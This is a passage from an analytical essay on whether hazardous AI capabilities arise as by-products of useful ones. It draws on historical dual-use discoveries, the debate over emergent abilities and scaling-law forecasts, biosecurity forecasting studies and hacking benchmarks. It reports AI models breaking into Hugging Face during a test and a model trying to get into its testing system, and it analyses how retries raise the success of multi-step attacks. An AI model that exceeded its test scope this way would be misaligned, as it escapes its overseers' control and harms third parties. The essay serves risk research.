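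British officials later played down the connection between the pesticide and the weapons. The head of the government's chemical defence establishment wrote in a letter printed in Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, that a government plant had made Amiton for ICI under an ordinary commercial contract, and that Amiton "was not known as VG". The contract was real, but Porton Down had given Amiton the code name VG.

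### Mousepox

Around the end of the 1990s, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia wanted to control mice with an infectious contraceptive. They altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, but the new virus killed the mice. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, it even killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and mice that had recently been vaccinated. This raised the fear that someone could make a similar change to smallpox.

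The result was less surprising than its reputation suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers' proposal had mentioned that the virus might be lethal, but they thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. Two review bodies read the proposal and, by Jackson's account, raised no issues beyond routine containment. The researchers' position was like that of an AI engineer who sees a 5 per cent chance that a model will develop a hazardous skill and goes ahead. Jackson also pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in related work. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) called the lethality unsurprising given what immunologists knew, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

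Before publishing, the team consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the work, and the Australian government didn't object. The paper came out in February 2001. The Federation of American Scientists describes intense press coverage, which intensified again after the anthrax letters that autumn. Nobody is known to have used the result to make a weapon.

### Nuclear fission

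In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements close to uranium in weight, but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize for discovering new elements, some of which were fragments of split uranium.

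Several people had seen part of what was coming. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might break into large pieces, but few colleagues took this seriously. The same year, the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, though he didn't know of an element that would sustain one. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody put the two ideas together until Hahn and Strassmann had their result. Within weeks of hearing about it, physicists in several countries were discussing bombs.

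The United States then deliberately built an atomic bomb. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Meitner refused to work on the bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944, when he learned that Germany wasn't close to having one.

### A drug-discovery model

The most recent case involves AI directly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to look for medicines. Organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to talk about how such software might be misused. Its researchers wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us" (quoted in King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). For the talk, they made their software favour toxic molecules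 instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

The researchers made none of these molecules, so the result shows only what the software predicted. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers later briefed the White House science office.

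Unlike in the other cases, the company had built the relevant capability deliberately. Its software had to recognise toxic molecules to keep them out of medicines. The company had overlooked that someone could use the same capability to find toxic molecules, which one question at a staff meeting might have brought up.

| Case | Did the researchers seek the hazardous property? | Did anyone foresee it? | Who made it a weapon, or declined to? |
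|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun, 1936 | No, they wanted an insecticide | Apparently not, though a 1932 report gave a warning | The German army produced it but never used it in battle |
| V-series, from about 1952 | Not at ICI, but military chemists did afterwards | The Ministry of Supply expected finds of this kind | The US Army mass-produced VX; Britain decided against mass production |
| Fission, 1938 | No, they were studying the products of uranium | Two scientists each foresaw a part | The Manhattan Project built the bomb; Meitner refused to help |
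| Mousepox, published 2001 | No, they wanted a contraceptive | The team did, but thought it unlikely | Nobody, as far as is known; the team published |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | The company wanted to detect toxicity, in order to avoid it | The conference organisers suspected misuse; the company had not considered it | The company demonstrated the risk and made nothing |

### From accident to project

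Researchers discovered tabun, the V-series and fission by accident, and governments then developed them deliberately. The mousepox discovery was also an accident, but no deliberate development followed. The drug-discovery case involved no accident, and the deliberate work was only a demonstration. AI developers may similarly notice a skill they didn't intend and then start training for it.

Discovery and later development contributed different shares of the danger in these two cases. Tabun was deadly as soon as Schrader made it, and the army then produced it in quantity. Fission in Hahn's laboratory could not hurt anyone. Almost all the danger came from the later work of thousands of people on the bomb, so it would be misleading to call nuclear weapons an accident because fission was discovered by accident.

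Efforts to turn an accidental discovery into a weapon can also fail. LSD came out of ordinary drug research, and the US Army spent years trying to make it a battlefield weapon before giving up in the early 1960s, partly because of the cost. Other weapons were intended from the start. According to the London Review of Books, Soviet chemists set out to create a new class of nerve agents and succeeded in the 1970s with the Novichoks.

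None of these accidents closely fits the accretion account, because each was a single discovery in a narrow line of research. They support the simpler claim that a search for one thing can turn up another. The deliberate-pursuit account fits the second step better, since governments wanted these weapons and so put money and people into them.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Individual stories can't show how often progress takes people by surprise. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, took a more systematic approach in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which examined how often technologies had made sudden leaps. Its researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, then looked for historical data on a relevant quantity, such as the height of the tallest building.

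They measured each jump by how early it came. If a quantity had been growing by *r* units a year, and it rose from *x*₀ to *x*₁ over *t* years, the jump is

(*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*r* − *t* years.

In the group's example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the group counts it as a 95-year jump. For quantities that grow exponentially, the researchers used an exponential trend instead.

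They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data. The Eiffel Tower, for instance, was a jump of about 10,000 years, but the group didn't count it because they didn't think the earlier trend was clear enough. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

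| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Were the builders aiming at that quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 | Yes |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Yes |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Probably in part, but no record of their aims survives |
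| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | As a means: a missile must be fast to go that far |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | As a means of carrying people to the Far East |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | No, they mainly wanted to get across |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | As a means: a shell must go high to reach a distant city |
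| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | As a means of crossing the Hudson |

The figures depend heavily on which trend the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing faster than that, and on the steeper curve that fits them best, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

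The builders aimed directly at the quantity that jumped in four of the ten cases and needed it for something else in another four. The clearest side effect is the speed of the 1919 transatlantic flight. Grace explains that aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then rose at once to about four times the speed of the best liners. Grace also points out that anyone following the similar trends in rocketry could have forecast the missile's jump. Steady progress in one measure can therefore cause a sudden jump in another, and observers can sometimes predict it.

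The search for high-temperature superconductors shows that people can aim for something without expecting to get it. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found superconductivity near that limit in a surprising material. Others rushed to try similar materials, and the following year one worked at over 90 kelvin.

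On this evidence, a sudden jump is a poor sign that something happened by accident. But the method also made accidents hard to find, because AI Impacts could study only quantities with a history of measurements, and people mostly measure what they care about. Nobody had been tracking how deadly mousepox was to vaccinated mice, so that result could not have appeared as a jump.

Grace raises the possibility that jumps happen more easily in quantities that nobody is trying hard to maximise, and there is some support for this. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, had no jumps of ten years or more, and both measured what developers were trying to improve. If the pattern held for AI, a hazardous skill that nobody was working on might improve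 more abruptly than a model's overall score. But the group didn't test this directly, and two AI trends are too few to settle it.

### Which accidents people remember

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it warns that its figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in general. The selection bias is worse for the five stories, because people retell them partly for their surprise. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls mousepox the most widely cited example of life-science research that could also serve harmful ends. Biology students are less likely to be taught about a researcher who set out to make a poison and succeeded.

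If writers retell accidental discoveries more often than deliberate ones, accidents will be overrepresented among the famous cases. Suppose that, of 1,000 dangerous discoveries, 900 were deliberate and 100 were accidental. If writers retell half of the accidental ones but only one in twenty of the deliberate ones, readers will hear of 50 accidental discoveries and 45 deliberate ones, so a tenth of all cases will make up more than half of the famous ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

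The replies to the British government's letters suggest that accidental discoveries like Amiton were rare in the chemical industry. In 1957 the pesticide maker Fisons said it occasionally found compounds exceptionally toxic to mammals. The drug company Glaxo said it very rarely made any, and Shell said it had none. The replies are only rough evidence, because companies that wanted to keep their secrets had reason to say little.

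The record may also be biased in the other direction, because it contains little about accidents that a company dropped at once and nothing about those that nobody recognised. Fisons explained that it took high toxicity as a signal to stop work on a compound, so it usually knew little more about it. If Hahn and Strassmann had been less careful, Fermi's accidental fission of uranium could have gone unrecognised for longer.

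### How far the comparison applies to AI

The discovery of nerve agents is the closest parallel to how dangerous AI capabilities could emerge as a by-product of useful ones. Insects and people have similar nervous systems, so a search for chemicals that kill insects will sometimes find one that kills people. Similarly, the ability to fix bugs in software, which customers want, is close to the ability to hack it.

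AI developers, however, have different commercial incentives from pesticide makers. A compound that harmed people had little value to a pesticide maker, so Fisons stopped work and ICI withdrew Amiton. A software company will pay for a model that finds flaws in its code, so an AI developer that discovers this skill in a model has a reason to keep and improve it.

Chemical hazards were also easier to notice than dangerous AI skills. Schrader fell ill, and companies routinely tested new compounds on animals. A language model can have a dangerous skill that doesn't show until someone gives it the right task. In this respect AI is more like uranium, which Fermi had split four years before anyone realised it.

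Turning the older discoveries into weapons took years. Six years passed between the discovery of tabun and the order for factories, and the atomic bomb took more than six years after the discovery of fission, even with enormous spending. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected its software in only hours, though anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make the molecules. A model that can break into networks doesn't need a factory, and its owner can run many copies at once.

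The most important difference between these cases and general AI models is breadth. Schrader's group worked on one family of chemicals, and the drug-discovery software had one main purpose. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that even a specialised biological model can have mixed uses, since one that helps design an antibody against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A general model has hundreds of useful skills, and each may come with a hazardous one. If it had 200 and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of bringing a hazard, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real skills overlap, so the true calculation is more complicated, but small risks add up quickly across so many skills.

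This gives developers more reason to expect some hazard but makes it harder to predict which one. The developer of a general model is like the Ministry of Supply in 1953, which didn't know what would turn up but knew enough to ask. But a general model is much harder to withdraw than a pesticide. ICI could take Amiton off the market and keep selling its other pesticides, whereas a developer that withdrew a general model because of one skill would also lose the model's other skills.

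## Whether capability jumps can be predicted

Predicting which hazardous skills a general model will have, and when, is different from wanting them. A company may predict an ability it would rather its model did not have. It may also work towards an ability for years and still be surprised when it arrives, as physicists were by high-temperature superconductors. Havlík (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He writes that people built neural networks deliberately and understand the simple arithmetic that each artificial neuron performs, but cannot work out from it which abilities a larger network will have.

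Surprise at a new capability is weak evidence that nobody wanted it. Forecasts are better evidence about intention because they can show whether a developer foresaw, or could have foreseen, an unwanted skill.

### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

Developers can predict a model's average error well. The most widely used scaling law gives the pretraining loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>,

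where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. If *α* were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many weights would have about half as much error from the second term. A developer can fit the formula to cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. According to Bengio and colleagues, such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

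Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's performance on a particular task does not follow its average loss. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A Google model that wrote programs barely improved as its size grew roughly a hundredfold, then went from solving 6 per cent of problems to 13 per cent when its size doubled. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is such a small part of what a language model does that the model's success rate on it can change greatly while the average loss hardly changes.

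A finished model can also have a skill that its developer discovers only later. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Extrapolation doesn't help predict such a skill, because nobody has measured it in models of any size.

The usual name for these sudden gains, emergent abilities, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples include arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Three-digit arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights, but in Google's LaMDA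 only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

One case shows that developers can want a skill and still misjudge how to get it. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later passed the test with PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but was larger, with 540 billion weights.

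Some capability jumps need no new training. Bengio and colleagues cite models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast based only on the size of the next model would have missed this improvement.

### The dispute over metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right, which is e<sup>−loss</sup>, then rises smoothly. But if an answer has five tokens and the test gives credit only when all five are right, the score is roughly that chance to the fifth power. The score stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

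Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option highest, so a model that raises its probability for that option from 10 to 30 per cent may gain nothing. The researchers also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

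Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match might hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even while the score stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply, which a developer worried about a hazardous skill would want to know.

In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that partial credit can be too generous. If the right sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also report that Du and colleagues scored models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights with smoother metrics and still found jumps. On several tests, the models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved quickly.

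Sun and Wang, also covered in the survey, compared more than 5,700 models on two sets of six benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. This supports the view of Schaeffer and colleagues, but pooling models could hide jumps. If one family of models learns arithmetic at 13 billion weights and another at 68 billion, their average score will rise more gradually than either family's own score.

More recent experiments partly reconcile the two sides. Training starts from random weights, so training the same design twice produces two different models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size, trained on addition problems, often fell into two groups depending on whether they could handle longer problems than they had trained on. Berti and colleagues explain that the chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size, although any single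 series of models might show a sudden jump. This split remained under a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested five model sizes with ten random starts each and found something similar within single training runs. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a task.

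Tiny differences can change the outcome. Havlík cites an experiment in which altering one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect as choosing new random weights. Suppose a skill appears in 20 per cent of training runs at one size and 60 per cent at the next. A company that could afford hundreds of runs could estimate these odds accurately, but a company training one very expensive model still couldn't use them to know whether that model would have the skill. The experiments used small models, however, so they don't establish how much luck matters in the largest runs.

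### Forecasting particular skills

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores directly, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear pattern, stayed flat or rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean curve in another's.

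The 39 per cent figure probably understates how many tasks can be predicted, because it counts only those that closely fit one simple kind of curve. Some of the other 28 might be predictable with a different formula, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques could help. But a developer has to choose the formula before seeing the large model's result, when several curves may fit the small models' results equally well.

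Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accurately predicted the performance of versions of Meta's Llama-2 from the computing power used to train them and the amount of context in the prompt. In realistic settings, noisy metrics and differences in how developers train their models often break the trends these forecasts rely on, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a formula in advance, but still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

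The most encouraging recent result comes from Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), who found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws held in models with as few as 4 million weights, provided researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly. Many researchers had concluded that the laws were unreliable in very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. They still warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate a long way.

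There is evidence that models trained on the same data and reaching the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. A company that is catching up and training on similar data could therefore estimate its next model's loss, find an existing model with that loss, and test what that model can do. The company in the lead has no such model to test. A hazardous skill that the first developer had no way to foresee could therefore be easy for the second to foresee.

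Even a perfect forecast of the results of pretraining would miss many improvements in capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire particular capabilities, and they note that experts disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

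### A task with ten steps

Many harmful tasks take several steps, and this can make danger rise suddenly even when skill doesn't. Suppose that a break-in takes *n* steps, that a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and that its success at one step doesn't affect its chances at the others. The chance of completing the first two steps is *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies it by *p* again, so the chance of completing the whole task is

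*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

A moderate improvement in a model's success rate at each step, from 0.80 to 0.95, makes it more than five times as likely to finish a ten-step task. At 0.95, each further percentage point adds about six points to the chance of finishing. With fifty steps, the rise comes later and is steeper. The model almost always fails until it makes very few mistakes, and then an increase in its success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its chance of finishing from 8 per cent to 61 per cent.

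Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that the jumps were an illusion. They have a good case about skill, but a model that completes nine of ten steps in an attack may do little harm. An all-or-nothing score can therefore be the right measure of danger, even though it exaggerates jumps in skill, because it is closer to what a victim would experience. A test with partial credit is still useful because it gives earlier warning.

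Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete. If it must finish at least half the time, the longest task has about

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. That gives about 7 steps when *p* is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Near perfection, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times as long. A benchmark of short questions would show only a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks like the end of progress.

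They also tested how models perform on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer immediately, even the best open model in this test was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. Models did much better when they could reason before answering. In a version where models received many words at once, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled over 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, handled 432.

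### What independence assumes

The formula assumes that each step is equally hard, that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, and that a mistake can't be corrected later. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the steps aren't independent in real models, though they found the approximation good enough to reproduce the published jumps.

A model's mistakes can lead it to make more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it became less accurate at later steps, and making the model larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. If a model has this weakness, using its accuracy on the first step to predict how well it will do on a long task would give too high an estimate.

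Steps can also tend to be easy or hard together, which makes success more likely than the formula implies. Suppose a model succeeds at every step against half of all networks, but at only 80 per cent of steps against the other half. It succeeds at 90 per cent of steps on average, so the formula gives it a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps. Its actual chance is about 55 per cent, because it always gets into the easy networks. Nearly all the difficulty may also lie in one step, such as finding an unknown flaw. The chance of success then rises roughly in line with skill at that step, with no sudden acceleration.

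The assumption that a mistake is final may matter most. If a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps can notice each failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent. Its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35 to 90 per cent, even though its first attempts are no better. A model that learned to recognise its own mistakes could therefore suddenly become dangerous, and a tester who measured only first attempts would miss the change.

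An attacker may also be able to restart the whole task. With 20 independent attempts at a ten-step task, a model that succeeds at 60 per cent of steps has about an 11 per cent chance of completing the task at least once. At 80 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance. The success rate still jumps, but at a lower level of skill than with a single attempt. Defenders who notice the first few attempts can reduce the attacker's chances.

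### Whether there will be time to notice

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, draws on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He thinks AI systems will learn to deceive gradually, as children do, and that people will see it coming "from far away" if they keep testing and monitoring their systems. He gives the example of a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to send Ng to the wrong room, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard her.

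Ng points out that even AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised the public, followed years of steady improvement. In his version of the ten-step calculation, a model must get ten independent digits right, like the numbers of a combination lock. Its chance of getting them all will seem to jump, although the number of correct digits rises gradually. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an account of the same research, likewise suggests that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

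The calculation supports Ng if testers measure the separate digits, but not if they only check whether the lock opens. Suppose a model succeeds at 70 per cent of steps, and testers give it 20 tasks of ten steps each. It will complete about 3 per cent of such tasks on average, so there is a 56 per cent chance that it completes none of the 20. If its success rate per step rises by five percentage points with each release, it will complete more than a third of such tasks four releases later. That leaves two years to prepare if releases come every six months, but less than six months if they come every six weeks.

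Testers who scored each step of an attack could have calculated the danger in advance, but only if they knew which steps the attack required. A model might find a route that nobody had listed. Someone would also have had to act on a result that still looked harmless.

Deception fits Ng's argument less well than arithmetic does. His children tried to fool him long before they could, so he had plenty of warning. But in Steinhardt's example, a model's answers would stay honest until it was very good at deceiving its raters. Ng may be right that no capability appears from nothing, but people can see a capability grow only if it appears in the model's behavior or testers find a way to elicit it.

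### What experts expected

Most research on scaling has used ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a dangerous capability directly in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

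For one question, the forecasters had to predict when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot difficult virology experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected an AI system to match the best team after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

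A later study by the same institute found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

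| Question | Who forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the best of five virology teams on the troubleshooting test? | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices will complete the three tasks with the internet alone? | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists | 12% | 6.6% |
| How many will complete them with AI as well? | The same 77 people | 27% | 5.2% |

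Virologists made the largest errors in the second study. Their median forecast of the success rate for the group with AI was 40 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the superforecasters. Only about four novices with AI and five without succeeded, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but its result is still hard to reconcile with the virologists' forecast.

Experts underestimated how soon a model would answer hard questions about laboratory work, and overestimated how much such answers would help a beginner do that work. The two mistakes are compatible because troubleshooting a written problem is one step, while making a virus takes many, some of which depend on practised manual skill. People who succeeded at each of three independent tasks 37 per cent of the time would complete all three only about 5 per cent of the time. The need to complete every step can therefore delay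 danger for years after a model has passed an impressive test, though it also implies that success could then rise quickly. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only a slow rise. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7 per cent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030.

Forecasts of actual harm are harder to check. In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best virology team. o3 had already matched it when the second study began, after August 2025, but the median forecaster in that study still gave 0.3 per cent for a similar question about 2028. When 65 of these forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The two studies asked different groups of people,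 so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it does suggest that when a test score rises, people revise their estimates of danger less than others had said they should.

The experts in the first study also thought precautions could reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4 per cent if the models were also better protected against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. If a forecast leads to such measures, they may prevent the predicted harm, which makes forecasters' records harder to judge.

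### Hindsight about hacking

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It concluded that the details would have been hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise.

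Its evidence came from several independent tests. On ExploitBench, which measures whether models can write exploits that take control of a web browser, Anthropic's Mythos in one case wrote an exploit more reliable than the best previous human attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. The security company Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Many of these results involved chaining several exploits together, as the models did at Hugging Face.

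These test results are good evidence that the capability was known by the time of the break-in, and anyone who read them in the summer of 2026 could have foreseen it. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it much earlier, because the tests measured models that already existed. Epoch AI's index of hacking skill shows both models well above the previous trend, so someone planning a year ahead by extending that trend would have expected such ability later.

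The retrospective is also open to hindsight bias, since Epoch AI chose its evidence after learning what had happened. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the same author, repeats the argument that the attack needed no jump beyond the known level of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This clarifies the claim but isn't independent support for it. However, the tests were real, and their results did not depend on the break-in. One test also hinted at how the models might behave. The AI Security Institute had described a model that was given an impossible challenge by mistake and tried to get into the testing system itself, which set off a security alert.

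Epoch AI said it was hard to know how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, would take to match Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, outside estimates put the hacking skill of one open model, GLM 5.2, level with that of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Open models might catch up with Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar time, but a gap measured during steady progress may not hold after a jump. The safety of many networks depends on how long this takes, because a company can no longer restrict access to a model once people have downloaded it.

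## Experiments on whether dangerous skill comes with general skill

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has reason to ask whether it can train a capable model that lacks a particular hazardous skill. The by-product argument suggests that it can't, because hazardous skill comes with general skill in any good enough model. Some researchers have tested this by comparing models to see whether scores on hazardous skills rise with general scores. Others have removed hazardous material from the training data and measured what the model still learned, which is stronger evidence because it can show causation.

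### Scores that rise together

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. A model that guesses gets about 25 per cent right. For a rough measure of general knowledge, the researchers also asked each model 100 trivia questions and had another model grade the answers.

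| Model and number of weights | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 57% | 40% | 36% | 80% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 46% | 40% | 89% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 53% | 46% | 93% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 65% | 57% | 97% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 73% | 62% | 97% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% | 37% | 34% | 69% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 44% | 41% | 87% |
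| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 50% | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 61% | 61% | 95% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 64% | 63% | 97% |

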